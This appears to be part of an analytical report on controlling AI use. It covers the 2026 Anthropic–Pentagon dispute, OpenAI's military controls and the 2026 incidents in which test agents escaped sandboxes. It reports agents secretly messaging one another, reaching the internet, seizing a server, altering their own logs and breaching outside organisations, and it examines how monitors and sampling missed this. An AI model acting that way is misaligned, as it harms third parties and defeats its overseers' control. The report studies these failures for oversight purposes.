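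The FinCo case is weaker evidence on what caused the unapproved use. Employees had turned to unapproved tools before any committee existed, and AI tools became better and easier to find during the same year, so some of the spread would probably have happened anyway. The briefing doesn't count unapproved use or compare FinCo with a similar firm that had lighter review. But the leaders' account of the six-month wait makes it plausible that slow review added to the problem.

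Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend matching the review to the risk. At another regulated organisation they studied, a full committee reviews high-risk projects, medium-risk projects run on platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects proceed on their own with approved tools. Staff sort the projects with a short form, without waiting for a meeting, and check them again later in case they have grown, since a trial that is harmless with 20 employees may do harm with 100,000 customers. One weakness is that the sorting relies on each team's description of its own project. If Bing's staff had filled in such a form, they might have described the India trial as low-risk because it was small.

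Controls inside a tool can replace some approvals. A healthcare organisation in the same briefing routes all use of its AI models through a program that logs every exchange and filters out policy violations. Headquarters can then see what people do without making them wait for permission. But the log covers only use through the official route, so it misses an employee who pastes a client's letter into a chatbot on her own phone. FinCo made its secure chatbot hard to get, so it probably failed to log work that it otherwise could have.

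How strictly a company can control access to an AI system therefore depends partly on whether people can get the same thing elsewhere. In 2022 a product team could not download GPT-4 from another supplier, so strict control of the weights would have delayed the India trial without leading the team to run it in secret. FinCo's employees, however, could find a substitute for its chatbot in minutes. For a tool like that, headquarters would do better to give everyone the logged version on their first day and reserve committee review for projects that involve client accounts or confidential data.

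## AI models on classified military networks

FinCo's employees chose to hide their chatbots from headquarters, but on a classified network, secrecy rules prevent most of an AI developer's staff from seeing how the customer uses a model, even if everyone involved is willing to tell them. The developer's usage policy still applies there. In 2026, a dispute over such a policy between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached two federal courts.

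### What Anthropic could see

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes, in undisputed findings, how little Anthropic learns from this arrangement.

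On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot stop anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after handing it over. Its usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but this was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic would learn that an analyst had broken the policy only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a journalist revealed it.

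Asking about military use also proved risky for Anthropic. One of its executives raised Claude's use in a military operation with a company that had supplied software for the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later cited this as a reason for distrust. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. A developer in Anthropic's position has few ways to learn what its customer is doing, and it has one fewer if the customer treats questions as hostile.

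The Pentagon also lacks information, because it did not train the model and cannot easily tell what behaviors the training produced. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but they can only test situations that somebody has thought of.

### The dispute of February 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" before Claude could run on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

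Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and for partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these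 scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. A promise to act lawfully would therefore not rule out the surveillance he objected to.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, Common Dreams reported. The dispute was partly over whether the contract would rule out these uses. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that wording in the Pentagon's last offer would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

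On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The two sides may have been closer than these statements suggest. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". According to the commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, he had been able to remove the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection. That would have been a significant concession, because a ban on unlawful collection only repeats what the law already prohibits.

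### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that case on 27 August, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door.

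On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

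Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a control that works without any link to headquarters, but under the majority's reasoning it can also make any developer that uses it a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling makes the law presumptively reach "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

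The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of that work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. If the department followed Hegseth's January order, the contracts for both models allow any lawful use.

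The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, available on Amazon's cloud for US government work. Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme can use it. Choosing its users in advance gives Anthropic some control without reading their prompts, although a verified team could still misuse the model.

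### What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes excerpts from the contract and lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

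The contract excerpts are narrower than that list. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control, this clause does not prohibit the use. The contract also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, a looser standard than having a person approve every strike.

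OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. The excerpts support this only in part, because they give a date for the weapons directive but not for the "Department policy" cited in the clause about human control. A future secretary could change that policy and argue that the clause had changed with it.

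The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March the two sides added stronger wording that bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This addresses Amodei's example, but it leaves open what happens when a search aimed at foreigners unintentionally collects Americans' messages too.

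According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction does not appear in the added clauses that OpenAI quotes.

### OpenAI's five controls

OpenAI says a cloud-only service, a safety stack it runs, and its own cleared staff make its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's were. OpenAI also relies on the contract and its right to terminate it. The table shows who could get around each control.

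| Control | What it could prevent or detect | What it depends on | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Deter officials who would obey a written limit | Someone who sees a breach and may report it | Pentagon lawyers, who interpret the terms first |
| Cloud-only hosting | Keep copies of the model off drones and other devices | Control of the servers and the model's weights | Whoever administers the servers |
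| Safety stack | Block or flag requests that look forbidden | The prompts, and enough context to judge them | The Pentagon, if updates need its approval |
| Cleared engineers and researchers | Notice misuse that software misses | Clearances and access to the particular project | The Pentagon, which grants both |
| Right to terminate | Stop further use after a breach | Evidence that OpenAI is allowed to use | A government willing to compel supply |

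The contract is the best documented of the five controls because OpenAI published some of its wording, though the company chose the excerpts. The evidence for the other four is largely OpenAI's own statements. Michael's remarks about Maven confirm that military users have ChatGPT, but not where it runs, who can read its logs or what OpenAI's staff do.

Cloud-only hosting could let OpenAI change or withdraw a model if it controls the servers, a power that Anthropic lacked. But the administrators of a classified cloud may work for the government or a cloud provider, and OpenAI's post does not explain who holds the weights or who could copy them.

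OpenAI says its safety stack lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, and that it can keep updating the classifiers, the programs that sort permitted from forbidden requests. A classifier can recognise some forbidden requests from their wording. It has more trouble with surveillance, because legality often depends on facts outside the prompt. For example, an analyst might upload a list of phones and ask which ones meet every Friday. The same request may be lawful if the phones belong to a foreign spy ring and may break the contract if they belong to an American church.

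Someone has to investigate what the classifier flags. Suppose users send 100,000 prompts a day, and ten of them break the rules. If the classifier catches eight and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, reviewers receive about 108 prompts a day. A small team could check them if it could ask who the phones belonged to. Otherwise, it would have to guess which eight broke the rules. Claude Gov's monitor shows that a system can record risk scores that never reach the developer.

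If OpenAI can update the classifiers in its stack as freely as it says, it could block a request that it had allowed the day before, which ought to worry the Pentagon. In his memorandum against Anthropic, Michael warned that the company might disable its model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no means of doing this. Either the Pentagon trusts OpenAI with a power it feared Anthropic had, or OpenAI needs approval for its updates and has less control than its post suggests.

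Cleared staff could supply the context the classifiers lack. In its post, OpenAI promises forward-deployed engineers, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". This could mean that a researcher approves sensitive uses, or only gives advice when asked. OpenAI also says the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like advice. A clearance alone would not let them see every project, and if they found a breach, they might not be allowed to describe it to OpenAI's board. The board could appoint a few cleared members to hear such reports, and OpenAI and the military could agree in advance on what the other members may be told, such as the number of unresolved breaches.

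Like Kaufman's rangers, OpenAI's engineers could come to side with the people they work among and be slow to report them. Besides rotating the engineers, OpenAI could put the safety researchers under someone with no sales target.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". Like withholding grants from states, termination would also hurt the party imposing it, and the government might resist. In February Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation, and he later said the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. A developer that wanted to leave during a war could expect similar pressure.

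### Whether cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", meaning that the model runs on the weapon or on a device near it. Since the agreement covers only cloud deployment, the company is "confident" that its models cannot power such weapons.

The argument holds for weapons that must work without a communication link. A drone that must choose a target after an enemy jams its radio cannot query a distant data centre, and a missile defence gun with less than a second to react has no time to do so.

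Many other weapons have a link and more time. Suppose a drone sends pictures by satellite to a model in a data centre, which picks out a vehicle and returns its coordinates three seconds later. A parked missile launcher will still be there, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour will have travelled 50 metres, but a simple tracking program on the drone could follow it. If the drone then attacks without anyone's approval, a machine has selected and engaged the target, even though the large model ran only in the data centre.

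Amodei defines full autonomy by the absence of a human, which is a better test than where the software runs. OpenAI's own contract bans independently directing weapons, which suggests that a cloud model could do so, since the ban would otherwise have little purpose. The company may sensibly want several safeguards in case one fails, but then its argument cannot rest on the hosting arrangement alone.

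A more direct control would require a person to approve each target before the weapon can fire. If a model proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer reviews them all, the officer has an average of 12 seconds for each, so the control would have to measure more than whether the officer clicked a button. A log could record who approved each target, how long the review took and what evidence the officer opened, but OpenAI would see the log only if the Pentagon allowed it.

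### Who decides what is permitted

The Pentagon has a strong case against letting a supplier decide on exceptions during an operation. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the department on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. A commander under missile attack could not reasonably wait for that approval.

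Refusals can also be mistaken. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. In a battle, such a fix might come too late. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this "operational uncertainty".

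Anthropic's restrictions may also affect companies that never discussed them with it. In a November 2026 CNBC interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers". His list goes beyond the two exceptions Amodei had insisted on, and the District Court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the other restrictions. But a weapons maker that builds Claude into its software still needs to know which terms apply.

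These arguments are stronger against a veto during an operation than against a limit that both sides know beforehand. A customer that knows a product will not do a certain job can buy another one. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Michael himself said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Once it also had ChatGPT and Grok, no company's refusal could stop it from acting.

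Someone has to decide what "all lawful purposes" covers, so the standard is less neutral than it looks. On a classified network, the customer's own lawyers will usually decide first, and outsiders may never learn what they concluded. In Rolling Stone's *What the Anthropic Lawsuit Means for the Future of AI in Warfare*, a critic, Toh, accuses the Pentagon of "exploiting legal gray areas" over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The US Supreme Court has not directly settled how the Constitution protects Americans when the government uses AI. An official could therefore act in good faith, stay within the department's view of the law and still do what the developer meant to prevent.

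Law, contract and technical limits suit different parts of the problem. Elected lawmakers have the best claim to decide how far a government may watch its citizens. A developer knows more about where its model fails, so it has good reason to insist in its contract on tests before anyone relies on the model to choose targets. The Pentagon should be able to check the results, because the developer could otherwise present a moral objection as a technical one. Technical limits work best where software can recognise the forbidden act, such as a command sent directly to a weapon.

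A developer's contract binds only its own customers. Anthropic kept its two limits, and within seven months the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to competitors. Legislation could bind every supplier and the government. In July 2026 OpenAI said that it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To be enforceable on a classified network, such a law would need to give inspectors clearance to read the logs and the right to report their findings to Congress.

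## The 2026 AI test breaches: what headquarters knew and when

Secrecy rules keep an AI developer from seeing how the military uses its model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic learned that they had also missed serious events in their own tests, even though nothing prevented them from reading the logs. The developers were measuring how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. Some agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

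The field teams in these cases were OpenAI's research and security staff and Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several leading developers.

### The dates

| Case | Who ran the test | First break-in | When the company understood it | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | – | 18 June | – | 10 September, to the government |
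| Anthropic: three organisations | Irregular | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July; one still not reached on 30 July |
| Meta: one outside service | Irregular | – | Still investigating on 6 August | – |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected the breach of its systems itself. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested both companies were looking at the same incident.

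Anthropic's case came to light because OpenAI went public on 21 July and Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. The earliest break-in happened no later than 30 April, so at least 88 days passed before Anthropic sent its notices. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the government.

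Meta's case became public when the news site The Information reported it, a day after Meta launched a coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than most of these delays. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have changed little. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its notices three days after finding the break-ins. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before that discovery, when nobody had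 read the evidence.

### How the isolation rule got lost

Anthropic intended the tests at Irregular to run without internet access. That rule had to pass from Anthropic to Irregular's designers, and then into the network settings and the model's written instructions. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the network settings allowed access. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the access until the July review.

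Anthropic's report gives two different causes, a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration. If a technician knows the rule but enters a setting wrongly, a test of the setting will catch the mistake. After a misunderstanding, a test may miss the mistake because the technician may have chosen the setting he thought the client wanted. The remedy for a misunderstanding is for the contractor to restate the requirement in its own words before building anything, as Sherman did when he answered Grant's order. No published account identifies the conversation or document that led to the misunderstanding. The accounts also give no sign of practical drift, since none describes a check that people once made and later dropped.

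Irregular's statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, concentrates on one of the incidents. The company says it invented a name for the fictional target and believed that no real organisation used it, but because of "human oversight" the name matched a real web domain. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular also argues that a full test of a model's hacking ability needs internet access. If its staff already held that view when they built the tests, they might not have seen an open connection as a fault, but neither company has said so.

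OpenAI had a similar problem at the same contractor. Irregular was running tests for it that OpenAI says were "intended to be isolated from the internet", but a misconfiguration left them connected. Three competing developers had relied on Irregular to enforce the same rule, and enforcement failed for all three. Each developer could see only its own tests, so Irregular was best placed to notice a common fault. After Anthropic notified it on 27 July, Irregular had a strong reason to check its other clients' tests.

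Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that by 7 August Irregular was saying it had no "current open issues". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised the company's later post-mortem for leaving key questions open. The post-mortem did not say how many incidents there had been, and a developer choosing a tester needs that number to tell an isolated mistake from a pattern.

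Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the test began, which should fail, would have exposed the open connection. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model's instructions to contain an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access"). The order still applies when the settings are wrong, whereas a model told it has no access has some reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the test.

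Better wording alone would not have been enough, because one of Anthropic's three models recognised that its target was real and carried on. In a separate test, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. A test that needs the internet therefore needs limits on where the model may go and a person or program that can end the run if it goes elsewhere.

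### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief on 21 September, covering the OpenAI incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the brief's finding that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's August technical report is consistent with this and covers the weeks in between.

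In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server, and by 26 May they had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time "an internal team" noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. The report does not name the team or say whom it told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

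The server failed late on 4 July, overloaded by the agents' activity. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it and took it offline. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, reported the flaw to the software's supplier, and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new way of leaving messages. According to OpenAI, the importance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

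OpenAI's staff had chances to recognise the problem 46, 14 and six days before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI says it made the connection while investigating the alert of 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, rather than during a routine check, as the word "audit" suggests.

### Why the news stayed local

The people involved worked for one company and could have reached each other in minutes, so neither a broken link nor a secrecy rule explains the delay. It probably happened partly because they expected agents in a hacking test to look for weaknesses. Tracing the June alert to such a test gave the responders an innocent explanation for it, but did not show whether the test allowed the activity.

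The evidence was also spread over several weeks and possibly several teams. Staff in May saw messages and internet access, staff in June saw messages and probing, and staff in July saw a damaged server. Repairing the server was a reasonable response to the July evidence alone. Someone who had also seen the May evidence would have known that agents in supposedly separate runs were helping one another and had already been looking for a way out, so closing one route might only lead them to another.

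OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The company already had an AI safety incident response plan, but in August it promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who decides. These points were probably unclear in May.

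Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have led to an earlier response. Signals do look clearer in hindsight, and judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the on-call staff had correctly dismissed. The July decision is harder to defend because responders had by then found a full takeover of the server, and the tests restarted two days later even though the leaders in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing.

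OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is the company's own claim, made with hindsight. On 27 June, the right people received an alert and let the test continue, so a missing alert was not the problem that day.

OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the better monitoring. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot prove the alarm false within 30 minutes. The procedure now fails closed, since a test that could previously continue while the teams were unsure should now be stopped.

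Suppose, for example, that one unclear alert in 50 is real, a breach costs $5 million and a pause costs $40,000. Carrying on would then cost an average of $100,000 per alert, so pausing is cheaper even though 49 in 50 pauses are unnecessary. The unnecessary pauses will annoy the researchers whose work stops, and the people who answer alerts will feel some pressure to dismiss alerts as false. In a related problem at Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

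### Reading the logs afterwards

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs had led to a break-in, four of them against the same organisation. The records, some from as early as April, had been available all along, and searching them took about a day once somebody had decided what to look for.

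Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before that, the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally put only a sample of transcripts through automated review afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six runs (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 per cent sample a 47 per cent chance. A 10 per cent sample would have had only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents. A sample is good enough for estimating how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but a company has to search every run to know whether its models have broken into anything.

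Even a full search can miss incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's count later rose to four. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs, so a test needs a protected log as much as an offline site does.

A developer also cannot count on finding the problem before testing begins. Anthropic wrote in a September follow-up that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking test to see what a model does when it can succeed only by breaking the rules.

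The first messages on OpenAI's server also came from such tasks, in which the agents needed files they had no permitted way to reach. OpenAI had made at least one of these tasks impossible unintentionally. Test designers should expect that agents trained to persist will improvise when a task is impossible, much as Kaufman's subordinates did. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable before they run it.

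### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work immediately and changed their procedures over the following weeks. The table separates the steps they reported as done from those they described as still planned.

| Measure | Reported as done | Still a plan at that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitoring | Wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, with staff on call day and night (August) | Coverage of all work in which a model uses tools |
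| OpenAI: stopping tests | Hacking test disabled and the main model shut down (July) | A tool to halt any test across the company; an automatic stop if nobody answers an alert |
| OpenAI: decision rights | None reported | Rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart |
| Anthropic: outside tests | Paused, then resumed under new practices for testers (by 31 August) | Similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5 |
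| Anthropic: monitoring | Software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person (August) | An updated version for some training tasks, which remained paused |
| Both: embedded outside evaluators | Public commitments (September) | The evaluators' arrival, and any power to stop work |

Anthropic's practices for outside testers do the most to repair the chain that failed at Irregular. Before a test, the tester has the model itself look for holes in the isolation, under close supervision. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside that scope. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices. It had a contractor's promise before as well, and it has not said how it will check that these organisations comply.

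The embedded evaluators would help with that kind of question inside the company. In September Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive made the same commitment. An earlier, smaller arrangement suggests what they could find. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. When Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October, the permanent evaluators had been promised but were not yet in place, and no developer had described who outside the company could stop anything.

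### Who may stop a test, and who may restart it

Senior staff at both companies have shown that they can halt work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and in April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them. But a stop order, like other controls, needs a complete inventory. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work on the model family behind the breach was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version that was still in light use.

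Whether more junior staff could end an experiment in June is less clear. OpenAI's report says the on-call responders "advised", which could mean the decision belonged to someone else. Under the new procedure, those who answer the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves. US lawmakers from both parties have proposed requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch", according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (2026). A switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff who looked at the test saw no need to stop it.

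Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish who inside it can say no. An adequate answer would name the person responsible for the decision, give the arrangement's start date, and include a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also show that the company had used the power to stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that it had done neither. They cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had broad powers and years of concerns but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

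Naming a person is also risky. If the June decision had an on-call engineer's name on it, the company could blame the engineer for a procedure that senior people had left vague. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the named person to be senior and by judging the decision on the evidence available when it was made. They acknowledge that the theories behind their proposals do not show that the proposals will work.

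They would also give outside supervisors, paid from a common fund, a contractual right to stop a short list of actions, including letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. That right alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI's own rules already forbade what the agents did and nobody at the top knew about it. An embedded outsider might have helped earlier and more simply, by hearing about the May observation in casual conversation and asking the board's safety committee about it. This works only if staff may talk to the outsider freely.

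Developers could also disclose their procedures before an incident. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers describe which model behaviours they watch for, what they plan to do if they see them, and how staff report incidents. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted auditors would get the sensitive details. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes escalation and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could examine.

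Auditors could do that with an unannounced drill. They would plant a harmless but alarming event in a test on a Saturday night, then measure how long someone takes to pause the run and count the copies still running an hour later. The drill should include contractors, because an alert at Irregular would have had to pass from one company to another before anyone at Anthropic could act on it.

Restarting a test should be harder than stopping it. Any one responder should be able to pause a test alone, for the same reason that anyone at the island plant may switch off the AI system. Before a test restarts, a named senior person should have to sign a written account of what the agents did and why they could not do it again. If OpenAI had required this on 7 July, the person signing would have had to ask how agents in separate tests had managed to work together.

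## Choosing which decisions to delegate: models and field experiments

A rule that lets any responder pause a test but only a senior person restart it divides authority between the field and headquarters. Economists have modelled which decisions each should make. They start from the principal-agent problem, in which headquarters would decide with poor information, but the team's choices would lean towards its own interests.

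### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, headquarters and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. If headquarters learns everything, it picks the project it likes best. If it learns nothing, it approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because picking at random would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

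Reserving a decision for headquarters changes little if headquarters rarely learns enough to disagree with the field team. Suppose a poor link lets headquarters learn what it needs before the deadline in only 10 per cent of cases, while the team does so in 60 per cent. If headquarters has the right to decide, it acts on its own knowledge in 10 per cent of cases and on the team's proposal in 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). In the other 36 per cent, neither knows enough to act. Giving the team that right would change the outcome in at most 6 per cent of cases, those in which both know enough to have a view. If a better link let headquarters learn what it needs in 70 per cent of cases, that figure would be 42 per cent.

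This result assumes that an average proposal is better than none, which is often not a safe assumption for a safety group. Aghion and Tirole point out that when one of the projects would cause a loss, an uninformed headquarters can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence ruling out that project. A safety group that cannot judge a new permission for an AI system could likewise require a record of how the system behaved in a test with a stuck sensor.

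Formal authority also affects how hard the team works to understand the problem. A team that expects headquarters to overrule it has less reason to investigate, so closer supervision reduces local initiative somewhat. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand which action is wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A ban on letting an AI system control chemical dosing is similar to the embezzlement case, so headquarters can enforce it strictly without reducing initiative. But strict supervision may discourage the initiative needed to find a safe way to work around a broken sensor.

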